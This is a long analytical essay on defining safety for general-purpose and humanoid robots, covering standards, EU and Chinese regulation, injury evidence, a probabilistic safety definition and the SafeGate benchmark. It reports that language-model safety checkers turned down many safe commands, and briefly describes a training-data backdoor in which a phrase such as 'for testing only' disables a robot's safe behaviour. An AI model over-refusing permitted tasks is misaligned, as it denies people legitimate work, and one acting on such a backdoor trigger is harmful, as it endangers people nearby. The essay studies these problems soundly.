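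The scheme suits a general-purpose robot better than a list of robot types because it scores the robot's body separately from its job. When the robot moves from a warehouse to a home, its physical scores stay the same and its application scores change. A regulator could attach a requirement to a score, such as a better fallback state for any balancing robot used among untrained people.

The scores only rank robots, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as level 2, and adding up the levels would be meaningless. A general-purpose robot would also score near the top of most scales, so it would always face the strictest rules unless its classification could change with the task. The group describes residential robots as working in changing surroundings on tasks that "may remain constant", but if a robot takes any instruction, its tasks change too.

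### One humanoid in a warehouse, a home and elder care

The study also lists the main risks, the standards that might apply and the work still needed for nine uses of humanoids. The uses are warehousing, manufacturing, maintenance, reception, security, outdoor delivery, general help at home, support for elderly and disabled people, and childcare and education. The study lists ISO 10218 for three uses and ISO 13482 for six, and maintenance is counted in both groups. It lists neither standard for security work in public places, and instead lists documents about human wellbeing and attacks on machine-learning systems.

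Suppose a company builds one humanoid and sells it for three of these jobs. The last row of the table uses the group's own scale for how demanding the people nearby are.

| | Warehouse | Home | Elder care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Collisions in crowded aisles, awkward loads | Privacy and cyberattacks, overreliance, clutter | Close physical care, emotional dependence, privacy, poor fit to the person |
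| Existing standards | ISO 10218, ISO/TS 15066 | ISO 13482, IEEE 7001 | ISO 13482, IEC 80601-2-77 |
| Proposed additions | Guidance on repetitive handling | Consumer certification | Care robot standards, measures of behaviour |
| People nearby (0 to 4) | 2, trained staff | 3, untrained people | 4, vulnerable people |

In a warehouse, the employer can train everyone and keep children out, so contact limits based on healthy adults make some sense. At home, users are untrained and the robot brings cameras into their bedrooms, so privacy becomes a main concern. IEEE 7001, a standard on making autonomous systems transparent, also becomes relevant. In elder care, contact is part of the job. Prather and Keller's report describes helping an elderly person out of bed as "currently beyond the collaborative standard", meaning the rules for robot arms that share a workspace with people.

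The robot's weight, motors and software could be identical in all three places, but who might get hurt, how, and which document the manufacturer has to consult would differ. This supports the view that safety depends on the use as much as on the robot.

Some of the entries are doubtful, however. Physical injury is missing from the main risks at home, although the same report warns that a collapsing humanoid of over 60 kilograms could trap a pet or a toddler. IEC 80601-2-77 is an odd choice for elder care because it covers surgical equipment with instruments that enter the body.

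The home is also a single entry in the table, so a robot that folds towels and then slices an onion has the same listed risks and standards for both tasks. Classifying robots by sector can alert makers to expect untrained people, but it cannot set task-specific requirements, such as keeping the knife away from them.

The study group's attention to privacy and trust corrects an imbalance in research. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most focused on physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions.

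### Europe: the defined task and the self-evolving machine

European law will apply to humanoids before the new standards are ready. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique notes that recent delays to the AI Act do not change this date. The guide it summarises advises buyers to decide where a humanoid will work, what it will do and which people it will encounter before they talk to a manufacturer, because the applicable rules depend on the robot's actual use.

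Like ISO 12100, the regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, adds rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise from the way the behaviour is intended to evolve, if the manufacturer can foresee them when it puts the machine on the market. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.

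This last rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. If the manufacturer defines the task as "housework", the rule forbids almost nothing indoors. If the manufacturer lists every permitted chore, the rule restricts the robot somewhat, but the robot can no longer take open-ended instructions. The manufacturer could instead permit some kinds of action, such as lifting objects under five kilograms, and forbid others, such as carrying hot oil. Somebody would then have to show that the robot can tell which kind an instruction calls for.

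It is also unclear which robots count as self-evolving. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen clearly does. A robot whose network stays fixed after it leaves the factory does not count under a narrow reading, although it may respond to a new instruction in a way that nobody tested.

Annex I of the regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems only if they are self-evolving and perform a safety function. A learned system that detects people and triggers the brakes might qualify. A planner that decides to lay a blanket over a heater performs no safety function in the usual sense, so it could avoid this assessment, though the manufacturer itself would still have to assess the hazard.

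Under the AI Act as originally written, AI that served as a safety component in machinery could face both the act's rules for high-risk systems and the machinery rules, according to the law firm Cooley. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes how the question of whether both should apply nearly derailed negotiations over amending the act. Parliament's negotiators wanted to exempt products such as machinery, toys and medical devices from the act altogether, arguing that these were already heavily regulated.

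The legislators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the transport technology association ERTICO. The amendment moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, says EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, the act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, and in principle a manufacturer doesn't need a separate conformity assessment under the act.

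The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* says that until then the regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's specific duties on matters such as data governance and bias. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never brakes, leaving no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

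That slightly overstates the gap, since the regulation has rules on self-evolving behaviour and still requires a full risk assessment. But the criticism is fair about training data. For a robot that might not recognise a crawling child as a person, the choice of training images is a safety decision, and a general duty to assess risks gives an inspector little to check that choice against.

Manufacturers also lack a standard that would give them a presumption of conformity. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that work on a European version of ISO 25785-1 began in January 2026. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS (2026), links that version to the Machinery Regulation but doesn't list it as harmonised. Until harmonised standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments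 on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology as well to avoid liability. For a humanoid, that means a full risk assessment under ISO 12100, in which the manufacturer has to identify the hazards itself because no committee has already listed them.

### China writes many standards, and America has one that almost fits

China is building a national set of standards specifically for humanoids. In March 2026 officials presented the first version, which more than 120 research institutes and companies helped develop. Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* lists its six parts: basic common standards, computing, limbs, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

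In August, China's industry ministry issued a draft guideline calling for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft defines humanoids by their human-like form and their ability to do complex tasks autonomously, whereas ISO and the IEEE group both avoided defining them by shape. It also calls for grading robots' capabilities, giving each robot a unique identifier, and assessing the technology's social effects. Public comments closed on 23 September.

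The number of standards is a poor measure of how safe the robots will be, because many of the standards will cover parts, interfaces and performance. Deployment is also outpacing the rules. In June the ministry and the regulator of state assets launched a programme that aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, with the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots, many of which could be at work before the safety standards exist.

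Prather and Keller found only one safety standard that does not exclude balancing robots, the US standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. Its scope does not depend on how a robot moves, so a legged machine with arms could fit. The standard requires the robot to stay stable while travelling, but its tests cover only tipping under a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. That is how a wheeled robot with an arm would fall, whereas a humanoid can topple without carrying anything.

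American employers also have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. That duty applies whatever the robot looks like, but it protects employees, not families with robots at home.

Some of the industry wants to keep binding rules to a minimum. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, recently made six recommendations to US policymakers, one of which was to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation. The others included a national robotics strategy, less dependence on imported parts and help for small manufacturers. Le Fil Robotique notes that Agility has a commercial interest in shaping the rules before regulators fix them. Agility also has practical experience with working humanoids that committees should consider, but its request doesn't show what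 federal agencies will do.

### Injuries and disputes

There is very little public record of harm from humanoids. In the best-known dispute, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleged that Figure had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

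A complaint gives only one side's account. If the refrigerator story is accurate, it shows that the robot could move with dangerous force, but not how often it did so or whether a person could have been in the way. Videos from China in 2025 are also hard to use as evidence. One shows a humanoid lurching towards a festival crowd, and another shows a humanoid thrashing while hanging from a frame. Without a technical report, a viewer cannot tell whether the software, a sensor or the operator was at fault.

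Official statistics do not show how often humanoids injure people. Layne's count of American robot deaths ends in 2017, before companies began deploying humanoids in earnest. NIOSH has no standard code for robot injuries, so a blow from a falling humanoid could appear in the records as an ordinary machinery accident. An accident in a private home might not appear in workplace records. China's proposed identifiers would help investigators trace a robot's history if someone also recorded the accidents.

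A short list of injuries is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially while few humanoids work close to people. To show with 95% confidence that a humanoid falls on someone no more than once in 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours of work near people without such a fall. Ten robots working 2,000 hours a year each would take 18 months to log those hours. If the company changed the balancing software halfway through, the first nine months would be weaker evidence.

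## What a unified definition would have to assume

None of the standards in preparation offers a single definition of safety for a robot that does many tasks in many places. Combining parts of the existing definitions could produce one, but the assumptions it would require are a harder problem.

### A candidate definition

The definition below is a synthesis, and no standards body or research group has proposed it in this form. A robot is safe in a given context if, under stated assumptions about people and surroundings, the probability of each severity of harm over a stated period stays within that context's limit. In symbols:

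P(H_s | A, c) ≤ L_s(c) for every severity s

- c is the context, meaning the place, the task, the objects and the people nearby.
- s is a level on a scale of severity, such as slight injury, serious injury or death.
- H_s is the event that the robot causes at least one harm of severity s or worse during the period T.
- A is the set of assumptions, such as the highest speed at which a hand moves.
- L_s(c) is the highest acceptable probability of H_s in context c.

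Several earlier definitions are special cases of this one:

| Definition | Bad event | Assumptions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set, worst case | Entering the set | The disturbance stays within its bounds | 0 |
| Chance constraint | Entering the set | The probabilities of the disturbances | δ |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | A crash that the car causes | Bounds on other road users | 0 |
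| Positive risk balance | Harm on the road | Ordinary traffic | The human rate |

Each row has a single limit, while the candidate definition has one for each severity of harm, so a robot that bruises people and a robot that breaks their bones can get different results.

The period over which risk is measured matters because small probabilities add up, as they do under a chance constraint. If a robot causes one serious injury in a million tasks and a household gives it 20 tasks a day, the household's chance of a serious injury is about 0.7% a year. A million such households would have roughly 7,300 serious injuries a year.

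### Which harms count

ISO 12100 counts only physical injury and damage to health. Obi and colleagues sort hazards into physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Their list covers fear and invasion of privacy, but it mixes harms with causes. An operational hazard, such as a robot attempting something beyond its abilities, may or may not hurt anyone. Sinha and colleagues add offensive behaviour, such as a robot making an inappropriate hand gesture. They also mention a robot vacuum that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020, which a definition based only on injuries would count as safe.

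Harms also need a common scale. Obi and colleagues use five levels, from negligible to critical. Because the candidate definition sets a limit at each level, the scale only has to rank harms, and nobody has to decide how many cut fingers equal a broken arm. Somebody still has to decide whether a leaked bathroom video belongs at the same level as a cut finger or a broken arm. Separate scales for injury, privacy and property would avoid that question. But if one robot leaked fewer videos and another cut fewer fingers, a buyer could not say which was safer overall.

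### Whose harm counts

A total for everyone can hide who bears the risk, as Koopman and Widen showed with pedestrians. Suppose a robot gives a family of five a 1-in-10,000 chance of one serious injury a year. The average is 1 in 50,000 per person, but if the toddler bears all of the risk, the toddler's chance is five times that. The definition therefore needs a limit for each group g as well as each severity:

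P(H_s,g | A, c) ≤ L_s,g(c) for every s and g

These limits can depend on consent and benefit. A patient can accept a higher limit for the sake of an operation, and a cook can perhaps accept one for a robot that saves her an hour a day, but neither can accept one on someone else's behalf. Obi and colleagues offer a reasonable starting point by counting effects on third parties who have not consented among their consequential hazards.

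A unified definition would have to let its limits depend on benefit. Otherwise it would either ban surgery or let factory robots cut people as often as surgical robots do. But if makers could raise any limit by pointing to a benefit, they could make any robot meet the definition. The benefit therefore has to go to the person at risk, and that person has to be able to refuse it. A toddler can't meaningfully receive the benefit or refuse it, so a benefit should not raise the limit for toddlers.

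### What the robot has to know about the context

The formula refers to the real context, but the robot acts on the context it has recognised. Suppose a robot seriously injures someone once in a million tasks when it knows that a child is present, and once in 1,000 when it has missed the child. If it misses the child in one task in 1,000, the overall rate is about two in a million. If it misses the child in one task in 100, the rate is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the misses. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) likewise points out that software verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if the observed state is wrong.

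A robot sometimes has to remember past events to judge whether an action is safe, because the current camera image may not show them. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a container whose lid somebody loosened earlier. Grasping the container by its lid was safe before the lid was loosened but is unsafe now.

The robot also has to handle missing information correctly. Many planning programs treat anything absent from their records as false, so a robot with no record of an allergy would plan as if the guest had none. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a robot planner that uses the open-world assumption, which treats unrecorded facts as unknown. This is safer, but a home contains too many unknown facts for a robot to ask about them all, so designers have to decide which ones matter for the task.

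### Bounds on what people do

A robot with a knife needs a bound on human behaviour for the same reason as the car surrounded by traffic, but the bound leaves out whatever happens when people break it. For any harm H, the rules of probability give

P(H) = P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | not A) P(not A) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A)

Suppose a maker shows that its robot seriously injures someone in only one hour in ten million, provided that nobody runs. Suppose also that a child runs through the kitchen in one hour in 1,000. Those two numbers establish only that the overall rate is no higher than about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the maker's figure. The true rate is probably much lower, since most running children will miss the robot, but the maker hasn't shown that. A maker should therefore state both its assumptions and how often they fail. IEEE 2846 lists kinds of assumptions about road users, but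 nobody has agreed on a similar list for people at home.

Deliberate attacks fit a definition based on probability even less well. Sinha and colleagues describe a backdoor in which an attacker plants text in the training data so that a phrase such as "for testing only" switches off the robot's safe behaviour. Random testing might never produce that phrase, but an attacker can use it every time. A probability based on ordinary use doesn't measure the risk from someone who deliberately chooses the worst case, so security needs its own assumptions about what an attacker can do.

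### Who sets the limits

ISO/IEC base tolerable risk on the values of society, and for factories, committees and regulators turn those values into numerical limits. Homes mostly lack such limits. If nobody else sets them, the robot's maker will, and the maker has an obvious interest in limits that allow more risk.

Obi and colleagues leave part of the definition of safety to the user. Their system keeps a library of hazard templates, which are formal conditions for preventing each known hazard. The researchers wrote the first set, but when the system finds a hazard that no template covers, it refuses to act and asks the user to create one. Refusing is cautious, but it means that a tired parent who wants the robot to make dinner may have to write a safety rule without the knowledge or time a committee would have.

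A division of labour seems more workable. Regulators could set limits for death and serious injury that no owner can loosen, and owners could set their own limits for fright, mess and broken plates.

Somebody also has to set a limit for all contexts combined. If the limit for each kind of task is one serious injury per million years, a robot that just meets it in 100 kinds of task will cause about one serious injury every 10,000 years in total. If the maker is allowed to define the contexts, it can meet any per-context limit by dividing the robot's work into enough contexts.

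### How long a harm counts as the robot's doing

If a robot leaves a box on the stairs at noon and somebody trips over it that night, the robot still counts as safe under a definition that includes only harm during the task. Obi and colleagues tested for this kind of hazard with ten simulated tasks in which the action goes smoothly but leaves the room dangerous for someone later. RoboGuard, one of the older systems they compared with their own, authorised all ten.

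Adding a time horizon would not repair the definition, because no single horizon suits every hazard. With a horizon, a harm counts if it follows within that time and would not have happened without the robot's action. But a peanut allergy may cause harm within minutes, a fire within hours, and a badly fixed shelf only after years. If the horizon were years for every hazard, the robot would be responsible whenever someone stumbled over a chair it had once moved, even if the family had walked past that chair every day since. It might be better to end the robot's responsibility once someone who understands the hazard, and not just a toddler who has seen it, has had a fair chance to deal with it.

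Omissions are harder still. If a pot boils over while the robot is cooking, its failure to turn down the heat should count as unsafe. If the robot is folding towels in another room, the same failure probably shouldn't count, although a person in that room who smelled burning would be expected to go and look.

A long horizon also delays the evidence, because a trial with a one-year horizon takes a year to finish.

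### A fallback for every moment

When something goes wrong, the robot needs a fallback state in which it can wait without exceeding the limits. The word "stop" covers very different outcomes:

| Situation | After a simple stop | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Arm bolted to a factory floor | It stays where it is | None needed |
| Humanoid in mid-step | It may topple | Take another step, then crouch |
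| Instrument inside a patient | It may tear tissue if the patient moves | Hold gently until the surgeon takes over |
| Robot carrying a boiling pan past a child | The pan stays within reach | Put the pan at the back of the stove |
| Robot helping someone out of a chair | The person hangs halfway | Lower them into the chair again |

A specialist robot usually needs only a few fallbacks, and its designer can choose them in advance. For a general-purpose robot, the right fallback changes with the task and from one second to the next. Obi and colleagues' system always responds to a violation during a task by halting the robot and rejecting every further action, so that the planner cannot override the decision. That prevents a faulty planner from making things worse, but it could also leave a boiling pan in front of a child.

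The robot has to reach its fallback before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to reach the fallback < time until the harm

A robot that needs 0.75 seconds to notice the child and two seconds to move the pan away will be too late if the child is 1.5 seconds from the handle. Noticing may be the harder part. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) warns that when a model cannot reliably express its uncertainty, the rest of the system has little chance to trigger a fallback before errors build up. The classical remedy is to run several versions of a model and treat disagreement as a warning, but Sinha and colleagues explain that this takes too much computing power for models of this size. A robot could instead call a person whenever its uncertainty is high, but too many calls would overwhelm whoever answers them.

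Some tasks, such as carrying a person down a staircase, have stretches with no good fallback. Under the candidate definition, the robot should not start such a task unless someone is standing by.

### Evidence that carries over between tasks

A simple statistical rule shows how much testing the definition demands. Suppose the robot harms someone with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that such a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set

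(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a company needs 300,000 trials without harm to show that harm occurs no more than once in 100,000 trials. A single harm during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

At five minutes a trial, 300,000 trials take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years for one robot running continuously. A company with a fleet could do that. But if the results apply only to one task in one kind of home, a robot that does 50 tasks in 20 kinds of home needs 300 million trials. A thousand robots running continuously would take nearly three years, and a software update might force the company to start again.

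The trials also have to be independent of one another and typical of the conditions in which the robot will be used. Folding the same towel 300,000 times in one laboratory provides very little evidence about how a robot will handle laundry in people's homes.

Testing shared parts separately is one way to make evidence carry over. If every task relies on the same brakes, 300,000 successful stops support all of them, provided that the brakes work as well with a full saucepan as with a sponge. Simulation is cheaper and safer, and Sinha and colleagues argue that a safety case must rely on it and on other offline tests, since testing dangerous situations for real is dangerous. But somebody has to show that the simulator is right. If a simulator misses a real harm in at most a fraction ε of trials, then

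P(real harm) ≤ P(simulated harm) + ε

To show directly that ε is below 1 in 100,000, the company again needs 300,000 real trials, this time with no such miss. Better statistical methods may reduce that number. Sinha and colleagues say that one of the central problems of evaluation is how to combine many imperfect offline tests with a few real ones.

### Task safety contracts

Obi and colleagues have built SafeGate, the most direct software version of the standards' approach. Their definition of a safe command forbids every foreseeable hazardous situation, so it is the candidate definition with the limit set to zero and no probabilities. SafeGate turns this definition into something a robot can obey.

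Take the command to bring hot coffee to the speaker's daughter. Once the system has authorised the command, it fills in the matching hazard templates with the objects involved, and the result is a task safety contract with three parts:

- Invariants must hold at every moment. For the coffee, one might require the cup to stay upright.
- Guards must hold before a particular action. The robot might have to confirm that the daughter is ready before letting go of the cup.
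- Abort conditions stop the robot at once, for example if a small child steps into its path.

Before the robot moves, a program checks each step of the plan against the contract, tracking where each object is, whether it is hot or sharp, and how close people are. A monitor repeats the checks while the robot works.

The team compared SafeGate with two older systems and with language models that simply gave a verdict:

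| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted | Asked about ambiguous commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 of 100 | 77 of 83 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 of 100 | 43 of 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 of 100 | 10 of 83 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 of 100 | 71 of 83 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39 of 100 | 62 of 83 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so comparing it with GPT-4o alone shows the effect of the added structure. GPT-4o alone accepted no dangerous commands, so the structure could not improve on that. It made the robot far more useful, though, because GPT-4o alone held up nearly half of the safe commands.

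SafeGate did less well on the ambiguous commands in the last column. Obi and colleagues treated asking for more information as the correct response to these commands, and SafeGate asked about only 28% of them. The team says that structured reasoning resolved others, but this conflicts with its own view that the correct response was to ask.

SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands, but by the rule of three, its true acceptance rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, a household that gave one dangerous command a week might see one accepted about every eight months. The team wrote both the benchmark and the hazard templates, so SafeGate may do worse on commands written by other people. In simulation, it blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The results on a real robot were only qualitative.

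A contract also has no term for benefit. The system's rules require it to refuse any task with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, so it would have to refuse to make a surgical incision. These rules are mostly right for a home but unworkable in an operating theatre.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal for AI in general, not just robots. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

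The components correspond closely to the parts of the candidate definition. The world model contains the context and assumptions, the specification contains the harms and limits, and the proof replaces hundreds of thousands of trials. If engineers could prove that the probability of a serious cut stays below one in a million in every kitchen the model describes, they would not have to test each kitchen.

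The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, is not against formal proofs but thinks many papers claim too much for them. He would rather researchers list the dangers and examine each one directly. He adds that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools. A robot's maker could partly avoid that size limit by verifying a simple safety filter instead of the network, but the filter would still rely on a learned network to recognise a knife.

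*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars to illustrate the gap between what a proof covers and what can go wrong in the world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. The proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to the article, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

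The article also argues that engineers cannot model the systems that matter most. One of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in a single minimal cell. Predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. A commenter replied that the article attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Those researchers also proposed proving narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

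The commenter's point applies well to robots. Proving that an arm never exceeds 25 centimetres per second while its controller believes it is holding a knife doesn't require a simulated human body. But this property is useful only if slow movement does prevent cuts and the controller's belief is correct, and the proof covers neither. So narrow proofs can rule out some causes of harm, and trials have to address the rest.

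Later work has partly moved away from physical machines. ARIA, a British research funding agency, ran a programme called Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple. Its original aim, as Ammann restates it in *Safeguarded AI*, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA (2025) then cancelled the second phase of a strand that would have paid a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine learning, because it expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Another strand, meant to demonstrate quantitative guarantees in real physical applications, now focuses mainly on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. One of the most relevant tests of such guarantees for robots may therefore not take place, though this isn't evidence that the guarantees are impossible.

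Other researchers are trying to train the world model instead of writing it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a program can analyse formally and whose error engineers can measure. Measuring the error would partly answer the objection that the model may not match the world. However, Yu (2026) stresses in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that high accuracy alone is not enough. A model that predicts 999 moments in 1,000 correctly does not make a robot safe if it goes wrong whenever a child reaches for the blade.

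### The knife, room by room

In all three rooms, a robot carries a blade past someone's hand at 25 centimetres per second, 20 centimetres away. The definition's eight assumptions take a different form in each:

| Assumption | Factory | Operating theatre | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Cuts and crushing | Unintended cuts, an interrupted operation | Cuts, damage, perhaps fright |
| People | A worker who gains nothing from the risk | A patient who gains, staff who do not | The cook, children, guests |
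| Context | Whether the gate is open | Where the blade is, what the surgeon can see | Who is there, what the arm holds, what the task is |
| Bounds on people | Walking speed | A still patient, trained staff | None that a toddler keeps to |
| Who sets the limit | Committees and regulators | Regulators, the hospital, the patient | Mostly the maker |
| How long harm counts | Seconds | Weeks after the operation | Until someone puts the knife away |
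| Fallback | Stop and lock | Hold still while the surgeon takes over | Lower the blade, out of reach |
| Evidence | Tests of one cell | Clinical data on one procedure | Trials that must carry over between kitchens |

An example with invented numbers shows how the definition works. The limit is one serious cut in a million passes for anyone who does not benefit from the risk. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers the 20 centimetres in 0.125 seconds, but the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, so braking cannot prevent contact. The risk therefore depends on how often a hand enters the path and whether anything else prevents the contact.

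| Person | Hand enters the path | Other protection fails | Serious cuts per pass | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, no gate | 1 in 10,000 | No protection | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Worker, gate with interlock | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | Yes |
| Nurse, with a colleague watching | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | Only just |
| Cook | 1 in 10,000 | No protection | 1 in 10,000 | No |
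| Toddler | 1 in 100 | No protection | 1 in 100 | No |

The movement and the limit are the same throughout, but the highest risk is a million times the lowest.

The factory passes because of the gate, and the amount of evidence needed is manageable. By the rule of three, 30,000 openings without an interlock failure are enough to support the figure of one in 10,000. The nurse's result is fragile because it depends on a colleague warning in time in nine cases out of ten. If the colleague misses two in ten, the risk is twice the limit.

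The patient is not in the table because harm to a patient has to mean an unintended cut, such as a severed nerve. If the patient would otherwise lose the use of the hand, a limit of 1 in 200 on the chance of such a cut might be reasonable, which is 5,000 times the nurse's limit. The definition can apply both limits to the same blade at the same time, which neither a fixed speed limit nor a single unsafe set could do.

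The cook could accept a limit of 1 in 10,000 for herself, and the pass would then be safe for her, but she cannot accept that limit for the toddler. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres while the arm stops, and the arm moves another 6 centimetres, so the robot has to keep the blade about 1.26 metres away to protect the child. In a small kitchen, the robot would often have to wait or cover the blade.

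All of that depends on the robot seeing the toddler. If it overlooks the toddler in one pass in 1,000 and otherwise keeps its distance, the risk is one serious cut in 100,000 passes, which is ten times the limit. To meet the limit, it could overlook the toddler in no more than one pass in 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 independent encounters with toddlers and no misses, in kitchens like those where people will use the robot. A company could run those trials with a rubber knife, but they would be expensive and cover only one object and one hazard.

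### Whether the definition unifies more than the wording

A sceptic can fairly say that the candidate definition unifies very little. Guide 51 already had wording that fits every robot, and the candidate replaces its one vague word, "tolerable", with eight blanks. A maker who is free to fill in the blanks can call almost any robot safe by setting a high limit and a short period and assuming that people behave well. Critics of guaranteed safe AI make a similar complaint, that the method moves the problem elsewhere.

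Even if the definition leaves some values for makers to fill in, it makes their assumptions easier to see. The makers of the two provably safe kitchen robots, which keep clearances of 5 and 50 centimetres around a knife, would each have to state how fast they expect a hand to move. If both arms take 0.4 seconds to stop, and the clearance is added to their own stopping distance, 50 centimetres covers hands moving at up to 125 centimetres per second, but 5 centimetres covers only hands slower than 12.5 centimetres per second. People reach for the salt faster than that, so a reader can tell that the lower figure is too low without knowing anything about robots.

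The form also prevents a maker from calling a robot safe without naming a context, or from offsetting a toddler's injuries against the time the parents save. But it does not set the toddler's limit, so one country could choose one in a million and another one in ten million.

The reply works only if somebody publishes the answers and checks them. A form full of invented probabilities could be worse than admitting that nobody knows, because a figure such as one in 100 million looks like a measurement. A buyer would need to see how many trials support each number, and for most household tasks today there would be very few.
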